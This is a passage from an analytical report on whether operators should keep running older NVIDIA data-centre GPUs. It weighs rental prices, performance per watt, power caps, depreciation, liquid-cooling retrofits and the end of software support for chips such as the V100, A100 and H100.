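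Blackwell prices may already have fallen that far. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late November. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, an executive at an inference company said multi-year rents for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had signed leases of three to five years on two Blackwell chips for up to 20 percent less than October's average.

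Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX, which rents GPUs to AI companies, cut its hourly Blackwell price for smaller customers from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Other evidence is less clear, since the B300's rent fell by 5.7 percent in the last full week of November but the B200's rose by 4.7 percent.

If all five-year rents fell by 35 percent, the H100 would rent for $1.15 and the A100 for $0.70. Replacing them would be worthwhile only if their rents fell below $0.81 and $0.61 respectively. Operators would keep both because they have already paid for them, while a new B300 would earn barely enough to cover its price. Falling rents therefore make operators less likely to replace old chips, unless they have already ordered the new ones.

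Once an operator has bought Blackwell chips, their capital cost is sunk too, and it is worth running them at any rent above about $0.56. A glut of Blackwell chips could then lower rents everywhere and make the A100 not worth running even where power is plentiful.

The calculation also assumes that the operator can swap a rack of A100s for a rack of B300s. Many older halls can't take liquid-cooled racks without a rebuild, during which power goes unused. Buyers may also have to wait for delivery. These obstacles favour keeping the old chips, especially at sites where the only available replacements are other old chips.

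### How much more work per watt?

Under a power cap, the difference in rent between old and new chips partly reflects their difference in performance per watt. Published estimates put the newer chips' advantage in performance per watt at anywhere from less than twofold to fiftyfold, so it matters a good deal which estimate an operator relies on.

NVIDIA claims that its GB300 NVL72 racks deliver up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of the Hopper generation on DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model. It cites InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The claimed gain comes from both new hardware and software improvements.

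DeepSeek-R1 suits the new racks unusually well. Its 671 billion parameters, at eight bits each, don't fit in the 640 GB of an eight-GPU H100 server, so the server has to store them at lower precision or split the work with another server over slower links. One fast network connects all 72 GPUs in a new rack. The racks' advantage grows if every user must receive text quickly, because an H100 server can then serve only a few people at once. "Up to" probably refers to a setting like this.

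SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips on frontier workloads. But it compares Blackwell today with Hopper a year earlier, so part of the gain comes from a year of software improvements, some of which may also work on Hopper.

The hardware alone improved much less. The table divides NVIDIA's figures for 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth by each chip's maximum power.

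| Chip | Arithmetic per watt (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth per watt (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| A100 80 GB | 0.78 | 5.1 |
| H100 | 1.41 | 4.8 |
| H200 | 1.41 | 6.9 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 8.0 |

From the H100 to the B200, arithmetic per watt rose by about 60 percent and bandwidth per watt by about two thirds. The B200 can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which roughly doubles its arithmetic again if the model tolerates the lower precision. The A100 has slightly more bandwidth per watt than the H100, which helps it generate tokens, but the H100 has a clear advantage in training and processing long prompts.

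Test results for ordinary models fall between these extremes. Ornn combined published speed tests with rental prices from 1 September 2026 to calculate the cost of a million output tokens on fully used chips.

| Chip | Llama 2 70B, which uses all its parameters for each token | gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
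| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

These costs are based on rent, so they can also be used to estimate speed, since a chip's hourly output is its hourly rent divided by its cost per token. The B200 rented for between 1.9 times (Nebius's September list prices) and 3.2 times (the November rents) as much as the H100. It therefore produced roughly three to six times as many tokens per hour, or two to four times as many per watt after allowing for its higher power.

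Ornn's most surprising result is that the A100 ran gpt-oss-120b at less than half the H100's cost per token. The gap probably reflects differences in the test setups rather than in the chips. The H100 rented for about $2.62 in mid-September. If the A100 rented for $1.35, it must have produced about 16 percent more tokens per hour than the H100 ((1.35 ÷ 0.12) ÷ (2.62 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1.16), with three fifths of its memory bandwidth and about a third of its arithmetic throughput. Ornn notes that the two measurements came from different third-party setups, and it estimated the A100's figure for Llama 2 instead of measuring it. A well-tuned H100 should beat the A100 on both models, though the A100 may come close on cost.

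### Running below full power

An operator can lower a GPU's power limit through the driver, and the chip then reduces its clock speed and voltage until it stays below the limit. The power that switching transistors use follows approximately

power ∝ V² × f

where V is the voltage and f the clock frequency. Near the top of the range, a chip needs more voltage to run faster, so power rises with roughly the cube of the speed. Reducing both voltage and frequency by 10 percent cuts this part of the power by about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). The savings shrink at lower speeds, because the voltage can't go below a minimum and some power leaks away whatever the clock does.

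How much speed a chip loses at a lower clock depends on the work. Token generation is often limited by memory, so a slower processor reduces its speed only slightly. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy, so its speed falls almost in proportion to the clock.

NVIDIA says the V100 can run at 80 percent of its speed on half its power. If an H100 could do the same, the chip would draw 350 W less, but the CPUs, fans and network cards would draw as much as before, so site power per GPU would fall only from 1.66 to 1.20 kW. If income fell in proportion to speed, the H100 would earn $1.28 per kilowatt each hour instead of $1.19, still far below the B300's $2.27. This small gain disappears if the chip keeps less than 75 percent of its speed, and it helps only an operator with more H100s to run on the freed power.

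Limiting a GPU's power makes even less financial sense when there is power to spare. Each hour, cutting an H100 by 200 W saves about 2 cents of electricity, while a 10 percent loss of speed could cost 24 cents of income. The remaining reasons to do it are lower temperatures and slower wear. Customers who rent a whole GPU would also notice the slowdown, so power limiting suits companies that sell tokens better than companies that rent out GPUs by the hour.

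NVIDIA now recommends limiting GPU power at new sites as well. It says a 500 MW site can hold up to 30 percent more GPUs if it runs them at their most efficient setting, which it calls Max-Q. With 30 percent more GPUs, each gets 77 percent as much power (1 ÷ 1.3), so the site produces more as long as each one keeps more than 77 percent of its speed. The extra GPUs are expensive, at $90,000 each.

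### The Princeton argument

In a December 2025 post, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, questioned NVIDIA's claim that old chips keep their value for years by moving from training to inference and then to general scientific computing. He doubted that there were enough buyers for these later uses, since NVIDIA was already selling more than $115 billion of data-centre hardware a year. He compared the old chips with used Teslas, which lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year after Tesla cut the prices of new cars.

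His argument about power is stronger. Princeton CITP cites a Silicon Data index in which Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient as H100s. It concludes that once Blackwell is widespread, running H100s in power-limited data centres will become "untenable at any rental price".

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the factor of 25. If a B200 did 25 times as much work per watt as an H100, it would do about 36 times as much per chip. A customer who could get a B200 for $9.52 would pay no more than $0.27 for an H100. That is less than the $0.48 needed to cover the H100's running costs, so H100s would not be worth running even at sites with spare power.

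The H100 does two to four times the work per watt, so it is worth much more. By Ornn's Llama 2 figures, it would match the B200's cost per token if its rent fell by 38 percent, from about $2.60 to $1.60. That is still more than three times the rent it needs when spare power is available.

Even at a capped site, an H100 that rents for more than $5.18 would beat a B300 on short rentals, so "at any rental price" is too strong. At the $2.10 an hour Kshirsagar gives for an H100, an operator with 80 percent occupancy would take in $1.68 an hour and spend $0.38, or $0.73 if it leased the hall. That margin is not small, although he also wrote that rents had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin.

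Kshirsagar's timing was also unlucky, because H100 rents rose. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contract rents of $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, by which time on-demand H100s had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most of the industry had expected Hopper rents to drop considerably as Blackwell arrived. Instead, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Ornn found that A100 occupancy rose from 74 to 90 percent between March and September, even though clouds offered 13 percent more A100s.

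The shortage has not disproved Kshirsagar's point about power, though. According to the a16z figures in Asianet Newsable, rents rose by 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200 between January and October, but by only 35 percent for the H100. The boom made the H100 more profitable and increased the income an operator gives up by using scarce power for H100s instead of newer chips. Kshirsagar would be right about what the owner should do at a site that could swap H100s for B300s at November's short-term prices.

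### What operators report

Companies that own or sell AI chips say the old ones are still busy. On an earnings call in August 2026, Mike Intrator, the chief executive of the GPU cloud CoreWeave, announced the A100 contract that runs into 2029 and said the price of earlier generations was "at or above where it was years ago". In late 2025 he had said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, CoreWeave immediately rented them to a new customer at 95 percent of the original price. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilisation.

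Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it had never retired an A100 server because demand exceeded supply and practically everything was sold out. ServerNews reports that some customers also can't move to Blackwell because newer AI chips sacrifice numerical precision that scientific software needs. That limitation would remain after the shortage ended. AWS had nevertheless cut its A100 price by about a third in June 2025, so the chips stayed in service partly because they became cheaper. High demand also keeps Google's oldest TPUs busy. Its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, said that seven generations were running side by side and that Google was turning customers away.

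All of these speakers have a financial interest in older chips staying useful. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy GPUs, NVIDIA wants customers to believe its chips are a durable investment, and Amazon and Google report higher profits if they can spread the cost of chips over more years. ServerNews suspects that Garman and Vahdat were partly trying to calm investors. Still, a signed contract is better evidence than an executive's opinion, and Garman's claim would be risky to make if it were false.

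The statements don't show that keeping the chips was the best use of the power. Amazon may be running every A100 it owns because they are worth more than newer chips in the same halls, or because it can't get newer chips or install them there. Tom's Hardware links CoreWeave's contract to power constraints, which also delay new data centres and so keep rents high for every chip already running.

Some owners do give up their A100s. In 2026 an IT vendor listed a decommissioned cluster of 9,600 of them on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about $6,200 per GPU, including servers and racks, but the cluster may not have sold at that price. A buyer with spare power would earn back the asking price in about 11 months if the GPUs rented for $1.35 an hour each, though these are the 40 GB version, which probably rents for less. The previous owner may have been short of power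 or space, or may have had no more use for the cluster.

### Depreciation and the off switch

Michael Burry's complaint that cloud companies understate depreciation mostly concerns their reported profits. Neither decision rule uses a chip's book value, so whether a company's depreciation schedule is too long doesn't affect whether it should keep the chip running.

Chris Brightman of Research Affiliates, whose three-year estimate Tully reported, mixes the question of whether a chip was a good investment with the question of whether it is worth running. He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, depreciation and cost of capital. By that measure, an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. That loss means the chip was a poor investment over that year, but switching it off would lose the owner more, because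 depreciation would continue without any revenue.

His fourth-year figure also looks too pessimistic for now. An H100 bought in 2023 was in its fourth year in late 2026. At $2.95 an hour and 80 percent occupancy, it brought in about $20,700 a year and cost $3,400 a year to run.

Bitcoin mining shows the risk of spreading hardware costs over too many years. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), by David Rosenthal, says that mining machines had an estimated economic life of 16 months, while their owners spread the cost over five years. AI differs from mining, though, because miners compete for a fixed reward, so each more efficient machine reduces what the others earn, and electricity takes up much of their income. AI customers can buy more computing when it gets cheaper, and an H100's electricity costs less than 5 percent of its rent. GPUs would become more like mining machines if demand stopped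 growing while new chips kept arriving.

Burry disclosed bets against NVIDIA's shares in 2025, and Research Affiliates sells funds that put less weight on expensive stocks than ordinary index funds do, so both gain if investors grow doubtful. By contrast, a16z, which invests in AI companies, finds that rents are 9 to 143 percent higher than a six-year schedule implies.

Accounting can still influence when a company switches chips off, because retiring one early forces it to record the remaining book value as a loss. If a company spreads the cost of a $300,000 server evenly over six years and replaces it after four, it records a $100,000 loss. Under a three-year schedule, it would have nothing left to write off. The company has already spent the cash in both cases, but managers whom investors judge by reported profit may keep the old server a year or two longer than the power-cap rule would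 justify.

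## Can older chips stay in place as data centres change their cooling?

Many older halls can't take a rack of 72 B300s, because they remove heat with air and the new rack needs liquid. As long as nobody rebuilds such a hall, the old chips in it face less competition. If the owner rebuilds it, they may have to remove working chips.

### How heat leaves a chip

Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat. The heat passes through thermal paste into a heat sink or cold plate, and moving air or liquid then carries it away. Heat only flows out if the chip is hotter than the coolant, and the gap grows with power:

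chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × R

A chip's temperature rise above the surrounding air is its power multiplied by its thermal resistance, which depends on the thermal paste, the heat sink's metal and the speed of the coolant. If the resistance is 0.1 °C per watt, a 400 W A100 runs 40 °C hotter than the air and a 700 W H100 runs 70 °C hotter. Larger heat sinks lower the resistance, and NVIDIA's H100 server has more room for them because it is 356 mm high, while its A100 server is 264 mm high.

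The coolant warms up as it absorbs the heat:

heat per second = C × flow × temperature rise

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kJ for each degree it warms, while a cubic metre of the water and glycol mixture in liquid-cooled racks absorbs about 4,000 kJ. The mixture therefore carries about 3,300 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature.

### Why air fails at 120 kilowatts

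According to NVIDIA, the eight-GPU A100 server draws up to 6.5 kW and moves 840 cubic feet of air per minute (0.396 m³ per second) with its fans at 80 percent speed. At full power, the air warms by about 13.7 °C (6.5 kW ÷ (1.2 kJ/m³·°C × 0.396 m³/s)). A rack of four such servers produces up to 26 kW of heat and needs 1.6 m³ of air per second.

The first 72-GPU Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, draws 120 kW, according to TechRadar. To keep the same 13.7 °C temperature rise, it would need 120 ÷ (1.2 × 13.7) ≈ 7.3 m³ of air per second. With only the A100 rack's airflow, air entering at 25 °C would warm by 63 °C and leave at 88 °C.

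Faster fans don't solve the problem, because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed. Pushing 4.6 times as much air through the same rack would take nearly 100 times the fan power. If fans used 5 percent of the A100 rack's electricity, or 1.3 kW, the Blackwell rack's fans would need about 127 kW, more than the computers they cooled would use.

Engineers can keep using air cooling by giving the chips more space. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) estimates that cooling its newest servers with air would take trays nearly twice as large. But the 72-GPU design depends on short copper links between all its GPUs, so its makers can't spread the GPUs over several racks.

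With liquid cooling, the required flow is manageable. Lenovo's GB300 rack, the later Blackwell version, releases 118 kW of heat to liquid and 18 kW to air. Lenovo's product guide specifies 59 litres of coolant per minute for liquid arriving at 25 °C and 177 litres for liquid arriving at 45 °C. By the formula, the liquid warms by 30 °C in the first case and 10 °C in the second, so it leaves at 55 °C in both.

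### What an older hall can host

The table gives the airflow for a 13.7 °C rise in several kinds of rack.

| Rack | Power | Airflow needed |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 server | 6.5 kW | 0.4 m³/s |
| One H100 server | 10.2 kW | 0.6 m³/s |
| Four A100 servers | 26 kW | 1.6 m³/s |
| Four H100 servers | 40.8 kW | 2.5 m³/s |
| 72 Blackwell GPUs (GB200) | 120 kW | 7.3 m³/s |
| Vera Rubin | over 200 kW | over 12 m³/s |

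NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* sets a more cautious minimum airflow for the H100 servers, 0.074 m³ per second for each kilowatt, which limits the rise in air temperature to about 11 °C. Oracle's *Capacity Requirements* uses nearly the same figure.

Conventional air cooling handles about 20 to 30 kW per rack, according to LG CNS, a Korean company that is installing liquid cooling for Vera Rubin (The Korea Times, *LG CNS turns to liquid cooling as AI servers push data centers*, 2026). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical rack averages 11 kW across surveyed sites, or 7.8 kW excluding a few very dense sites. At 76 percent of sites, no rack reaches 30 kW.

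An average hall can hold one H100 server per rack, or one A100 server with power to spare. NVIDIA's guide includes layouts that spread 32 H100 servers over 8, 16 or 32 racks. NVIDIA's *Cooling and Airflow Optimization* describes a hypothetical group of racks that produces 358 kW of heat in an area with 260 kW of cooling. Leaving an empty rack space between neighbouring racks raises the available cooling to 460 kW. This takes more floor space and longer network cables, which can't exceed 50 metres in this design.

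Spacing out equipment doesn't help with a 120 kW rack that has to stay in one piece. If a hall can't take such a rack, the operator's alternatives to keeping its A100s are air-cooled servers, such as those with eight B300s, or empty space. The A100s compare better with these alternatives than with a full Blackwell rack.

Halls without water pipes can still house liquid-cooled racks. Supermicro (2025) sells 180 and 240 kW units that take heat from a rack's coolant and release it into the room, for sites without a cooling tower or water supply. Meta uses similar equipment in its older buildings. The hall's air conditioning still has to remove all of that heat. A 120 kW Blackwell rack cooled this way needs as much air cooling as 18 air-cooled A100 servers with 144 GPUs, which leaves less for the older chips.

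Weight is another obstacle. The GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, or about 2,100 kg per square metre if its base is the size of Lenovo's rack. Four A100 servers in a similar rack weigh half as much. Designers commonly plan data-hall floors for an average of around 1,200 kg per square metre. Including each rack's share of the aisles roughly doubles its area, so rows of GB200 racks would average about 1,070 kg per square metre, just under that limit. Many older floors have lower limits, and the load under each foot of the rack may still require reinforcement.

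Power distribution is changing too. Inside a Blackwell rack, a copper bar carries electricity at 50 V, so 135 kW requires 2,700 amperes. At 800 V it would take 169 amperes, and the same copper would lose 1/256 as much energy as heat. Designers are adopting 800 V direct current for future racks. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, says some of these will exceed 400 kW. An A100 server takes alternating current at 200 to 240 V, so it would need converters to run in a hall wired only for 800 V, and few owners would buy them for six-year-old machines.

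### What a rebuild costs

STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* estimates that converting an existing site costs about $2 million per megawatt, compared with at least $11 million for a new liquid-cooled one. Airedale, which sells cooling equipment, paid for the project that produced these figures, and the project included only eight interviews. GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?* gives $4 million to $8 million per megawatt for a conversion.

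Even at $8 million per megawatt, a rebuild costs much less than the chips. A B300 in a 72-GPU rack accounts for 1.94 kW, so a rebuild at $2 million per megawatt costs $3,880 per GPU, or $0.12 an hour over five years with a 10 percent return. At $8 million per megawatt, it would cost $0.47 an hour. The rack itself costs $2.72 an hour per GPU.

The income lost while a hall is closed for conversion can exceed the cost of the rebuild. LG CNS and its partner Naver Cloud announced their conversion of the 80 MW Samsong Data Center in August 2026 and expect to finish building and testing in 2027. Suppose an operator had to close a hall of H100s for a year to replace them with B300s. On five-year contracts, the H100s would earn $0.83 per kilowatt each hour and the B300s $1.10. The lost year would add $0.22 to the B300s' hourly cost per kilowatt, and a rebuild at $2 million per megawatt would add another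 $0.05. Together, these costs would cancel the B300s' advantage. At November's short-term rents, the advantage is about four times as large, so the rebuild would still be worthwhile.

The case for rebuilding is stronger if the hall is inefficient. That calculation assumed a PUE of 1.3 for the H100s, but Donnellan and colleagues found an industry average of 1.52. At that level the H100s earn $0.70 per kilowatt each hour, and the hall would have to close for almost two years before the rebuild lost money. Operators can also convert one hall at a time and keep the others running, which reduces the loss but takes longer.

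In leased space, the landlord decides whether to convert the cooling. STL Partners modelled a 60 MW site that rents air-cooled space for $180 per kilowatt a month. With a tenant already signed up, the conversion broke even if the rent rose by 15 percent and became attractive at 25 percent. Without a tenant, breaking even took a 28 percent rise. The firm's *The retrofitting roadmap* therefore advises landlords with many small customers to wait for something like a major lease event. Tenants with old servers may lose their space when the lease runs out, even if the chips are still profitable.

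Building for air cooling can also be a mistake. Meta wrote off about $1.3 billion of data-centre work in late 2022 to redesign for the heat of AI hardware, according to *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

### Old servers in a liquid-cooled hall

A hall designed for liquid cooling may have little air cooling. Blackwell racks still need some, since each gives off 18 kW to the air, more than a whole typical rack in the Uptime survey. A hall for 40 of them would need 720 kW of air cooling, enough for 110 A100 servers. If the hall's full 5.4 MW of heat were removed by air, it could support more than 800 A100 servers.

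Vera Rubin racks are cooled entirely by liquid, according to ap Verlag's *Flüssigkühlung statt Luft*, so they leave even less air cooling for older servers. An operator who builds a hall only for these racks has no reason to buy large air handlers. Adding old air-cooled servers later would then require a separate building project.

Warm coolant makes it harder to keep older air-cooled servers in place. NVIDIA designed Rubin to run on liquid at 45 °C, which outdoor air can cool in most weather without a chiller. An A100 server needs air no warmer than 30 °C and blows it out at about 44 °C. Some operators put a water-cooled heat exchanger in the rear door of an air-cooled rack, but water at 45 °C can't cool air that is already at 44 °C. The old servers would need a separate supply of colder water.

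Data centres usually compromise by using air and liquid cooling in the same hall. Schneider Electric expects the two to operate side by side for years, according to CIOtrends' *Schneider Electric ukazuje cestu k hybridnímu chlazení AI datacenter*. The company sells both, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast, but Uptime Institute's *Lower density brings server efficiency and cooling gains* (2026) also expects the two to overlap. It expects most sites to install more total cooling than they need so that they can shift gradually from air to liquid. Old servers can stay while the spare air cooling remains.

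Uptime Institute (2025) found that most operators still relied on air cooling and judged liquid systems mainly by how easily they fit existing infrastructure. Meta cooled racks of 16 H100s entirely with air in Altoona, Iowa.

### Ageing fans, pumps and water supplies

The cooling equipment also wears out. In an air-cooled hall, staff have to change filters, check humidity and airflow, and service the air handlers. If clogged filters cut an A100 server's airflow by a fifth, the air passing through it would warm by 17 °C instead of 14. The chips would run hotter, and Titan's GPUs failed more often where the air was warm. Technicians can replace all of the worn cooling parts, including the servers' own fans.

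The larger expense comes when the building's air handlers need replacing. More than a quarter of respondents to the Uptime survey work in data centres over 15 years old. An owner who has to buy new air handlers anyway will probably consider liquid cooling, so that is when old chips are most at risk of being removed.

Liquid systems add pumps, hoses, seals and the coolant itself. Meta expects its coolant to last up to a decade. Nobody seems to have published comparable records for pumps and seals in GPU cooling loops, and the first large Blackwell installations are too young to supply them. A pump failure is much more urgent than an air conditioner failure because servers with cold plates usually tolerate only a few seconds without circulation, while a room of low-density air-cooled racks can go several minutes or more without cooling, according to Uptime Institute. Supermicro's rack cooling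 unit has two pumps that staff can swap while it runs. As Blackwell racks age, operators will need spare pumps and fittings as well as spare GPUs.

Water supply can matter to old chips because many air-cooled sites remove heat by evaporating water. Evaporating about 1.5 litres removes one kilowatt-hour of heat, so a 1 MW hall that relied on evaporation all year would use about 13,000 m³. Most use much less, and Altoona needed water only in the warmer months. If a town restricted supply, the operator could switch to dry coolers and chillers, but these use more electricity in hot weather, which leaves less for the chips at a site with a power cap.

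There seems to be no public case of a water limit forcing an operator to move or retire GPUs. *Nvidia’s direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win* (Hale, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin's cooling eliminates "pretty much all water usage", so a tight limit would favour new racks. Software can help older sites a little. In a pilot at one of Meta's air-cooled data centres, a reinforcement-learning system cut supply-fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent.

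### Moving to another hall

Old servers that lose their place in a data hall can still work elsewhere. An air-cooled A100 server is simple to move because it weighs 123 kg and plugs into an ordinary data-centre power strip. Available space is a better reason to move it than cheap electricity, which would save little because electricity costs only about 6 percent of the A100's rent. Owners considering a move abroad also have to consider US export controls.

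Data centre space is hard to find. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) puts global occupancy at 97 percent and forecasts that rents will rise significantly through 2030. The property firm also expects customers to choose sites mainly for their available power, because new grid connections take years. A buyer of second-hand GPUs competes for the remaining air-cooled space with ordinary businesses, which often need less power per rack and sign longer leases.

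A cluster of 9,600 A100s listed on eBay would need space for 1,200 eight-GPU servers and 7.8 MW of power. In a hall with 11 kW racks, the servers would take up 1,200 racks, one in each. At $180 per kilowatt a month, the space would cost $16.8 million a year, against an asking price of $59.7 million. The GPUs could cover that rent if they earned $1.35 an hour each, but the buyer would first have to find a landlord with 7.8 MW free. The servers would be easier to house if they were sold in small lots.

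No large operator seems to have published an account of moving its old GPU servers to another site. Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, reports an argument by Linda Li of Re-Teck, a hardware recovery company, that operators should plan the next use of AI hardware before they first install it or risk leaving valuable equipment idle. Her company would benefit from such planning, but delay does cost money. An A100 that customers rent 80 percent of the time at $1.35 an hour earns about $0.75 an hour after running costs. An operator whose eight-A100 server waits six months for space therefore loses about $26,000 in earnings, or $19,000 after subtracting the hosting rent it would have paid. That is nearly two fifths of the server's share of the eBay asking price.

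## How long does the software keep working?

An old server moved to another hall still needs software that can use its chips. A GPU keeps working after its maker ends support, but new programs stop running on it, and driver fixes end some years later. The V100 has been losing support in this way since 2025, so its dates are the best guide to what will happen to the A100 and H100.

### Six layers

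| Layer | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages its power and memory | NVIDIA |
| Driver | Lets programs on the host computer use the chip | NVIDIA |
| CUDA toolkit | Compiles programs into the chip's own instructions | NVIDIA |
| Libraries such as cuDNN | Supply fast routines for neural networks | NVIDIA |
| Frameworks such as PyTorch | Let people write, train and run models | An open-source project that Meta started |
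| Model-serving software such as vLLM | Uses a finished model to answer many users at once | Open-source projects and vendors |

NVIDIA releases its driver in numbered branches. A production branch gets fixes for one year and a long-term branch for three years, according to NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle*. New drivers run programs built with older versions of CUDA, so a chip can keep running its existing programs as long as it has a working driver.

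A new program runs on an old chip only if it contains instructions for that chip's generation. PyTorch's ready-made downloads include a separate set of instructions for each generation they cover. If the set for the user's chip is missing, the program stops with an error, even though the chip and driver still work. The software layers above the driver therefore tend to break first. Their maintainers have a reason to drop old generations, since each one makes the download larger and adds to the testing.

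### The V100, layer by layer

NVIDIA released CUDA 13.0 in August 2025. Its compiler can't produce programs for generations before Turing, including those of the V100 and P100. NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* advises developers who still need those chips to stay on toolkit version 12.9 and driver branch 580. Branch 580 is the last to support either chip, and NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives its end date as June 2028.

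The cuDNN library, which supplies the routines that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, was next to drop Volta from its newer versions. PyTorch 2.8 had removed the P100 from its CUDA 12.8 builds, partly because of download size according to PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*, but had kept the V100. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* announced the V100's removal because keeping it would have meant staying on an old cuDNN for everyone. That left the older CUDA 12.6 build as the only one that worked on a V100.

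The same release moved the standard download to CUDA 13.0, which has no V100 code, according to PyTorch's *Transitioning PyPI CUDA wheels to CUDA 13.0 as the stable (Release 2.11)*. Anyone who installed PyTorch the usual way on a V100 server got a version that couldn't use the GPUs, and had to know to look for the other build.

According to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026), 2.14 is the last version with a ready-made download for the V100. After that, V100 owners must either stay on 2.14 or compile newer versions themselves with an older CUDA toolkit. The project still compiles one CUDA 12.6 version in its automated tests, so its developers should notice if a change breaks that version. Compiling PyTorch is routine work for an experienced engineer, but each add-on that contains its own GPU code must be compiled the same way.

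NVIDIA's paid software for companies, AI Enterprise, dropped the V100 more abruptly. When version 8.0 shipped in November 2025, it covered the chip. In May 2026, NVIDIA removed the V100 from both 8.0 and 8.1, according to its *End of Life Notices*. The change applies to the feature that shares a GPU among virtual machines, and customers can stay on the version 7 long-term branch. The same change also removed a workstation card from 2023. The T4, a small Turing inference card from 2018, remains on the supported list, so age alone evidently doesn't decide which chips NVIDIA drops.

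The driver will be the last software layer to stop supporting these GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) still lists the V100 and P100 in its release notes for the June 2026 update of driver branch 580. In the notes for the newer branch 595, NVIDIA (2026) leaves both out of its product tables, though one line about CUDA still names their generations, probably by oversight. Support for the V100 will have ended in stages over almost three years, starting with the compiler and finishing with the driver.

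### When clouds switch chips off

Cloud providers can stop renting out a chip while its software still works. The table shows when Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud ended or will end rentals of each chip, and how long after NVIDIA announced it.

| Chip | Cloud | End of rentals | Years since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | Azure | August 2023 | 8.8 |
| K80 | Google | May 2024 | 9.5 |
| P100 | Azure | September 2023 | 7.4 |
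| P100 | Google | September 2026 | 10.4 |
| V100 (NCv3 machines) | Azure | September 2025, or up to June 2026 in some regions | 8.4 to 9.1 |
| T4 | Google | August 2027 | 8.9 |

Microsoft gave mainly commercial reasons for its first retirements. It said that newer GPUs usually cost less overall because they finish jobs sooner, and that old hardware makes it harder to keep the service reliable. It acknowledged that the K80 was still popular with students and with customers who ran small, steady workloads and wanted the lowest price per hour. Microsoft's *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* describes the P100 retirement as part of retiring "aging hardware". When Microsoft retired the V100 machines, it stopped any that customers were still using.

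NVIDIA's support dates explain only some of these closures. Google Cloud tied the end of its K80s to NVIDIA's announcement in June 2022 that it would stop supporting them. But Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* gives no technical reason for shutting down the P100 almost two years before the chip's driver support runs out. It recommended the T4 as a replacement, but Google Cloud has since announced that it will shut down the T4 in August 2027. A customer who switched to the T4 at the deadline will have to move again within 11 months. NVIDIA and PyTorch still support the T4.

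The V100 isn't on Google Cloud's list of planned shutdowns, although it is older than the T4 and has lost more software support. Microsoft still recommends another V100 machine, the NDv2, to customers who need to leave its programmable-chip servers by May 2027. Cloud providers seem to decide when to retire a chip mostly by what else they could do with the servers' space and power. The date a provider stops renting out a chip is therefore weak evidence of whether an owner could keep using it.

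### How long the A100 and H100 probably have

In late 2026, the A100 and H100 have full support at every software layer, including the CUDA 13 compiler, PyTorch's standard downloads, driver branch 595 and AI Enterprise 8. NVIDIA hasn't published an end-of-support date for either chip, so any date must be estimated from past support intervals.

Only three NVIDIA data-centre chips with known dates make a useful comparison. CUDA 12.0 dropped support for the K80's generation in December 2022, and support for the K80's last driver branch, 470, ended in July 2024. The estimates in the table are calculated by adding the shortest and longest of the three intervals to the announcement date of the A100 or H100.

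| Chip | Announced | New CUDA versions drop it | Last driver branch ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | December 2022 (8.1 years) | July 2024 (9.7 years) |
| P100 | April 2016 | August 2025 (9.3 years) | June 2028 (12.2 years) |
| V100 | May 2017 | August 2025 (8.3 years) | June 2028 (11.1 years) |
| A100 (estimate) | May 2020 | mid-2028 to late 2029 | early 2030 to mid-2032 |
| H100 (estimate) | March 2022 | spring 2030 to mid-2031 | late 2031 to spring 2034 |

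Three chips are a small sample, and two of them lost support on the same day. NVIDIA might support the A100 for longer because far more customers depend on it. It might also end support sooner, because it now releases a new generation almost every year and has to test its software on each one.

The community-run site endoflife.date lists a long-term driver, branch 620, released on 4 November 2026 with security fixes until November 2029. If it covers the A100, as branch 595 does, the chip will have a maintained driver for nearly all of 2029, the year CoreWeave's A100 contract ends.

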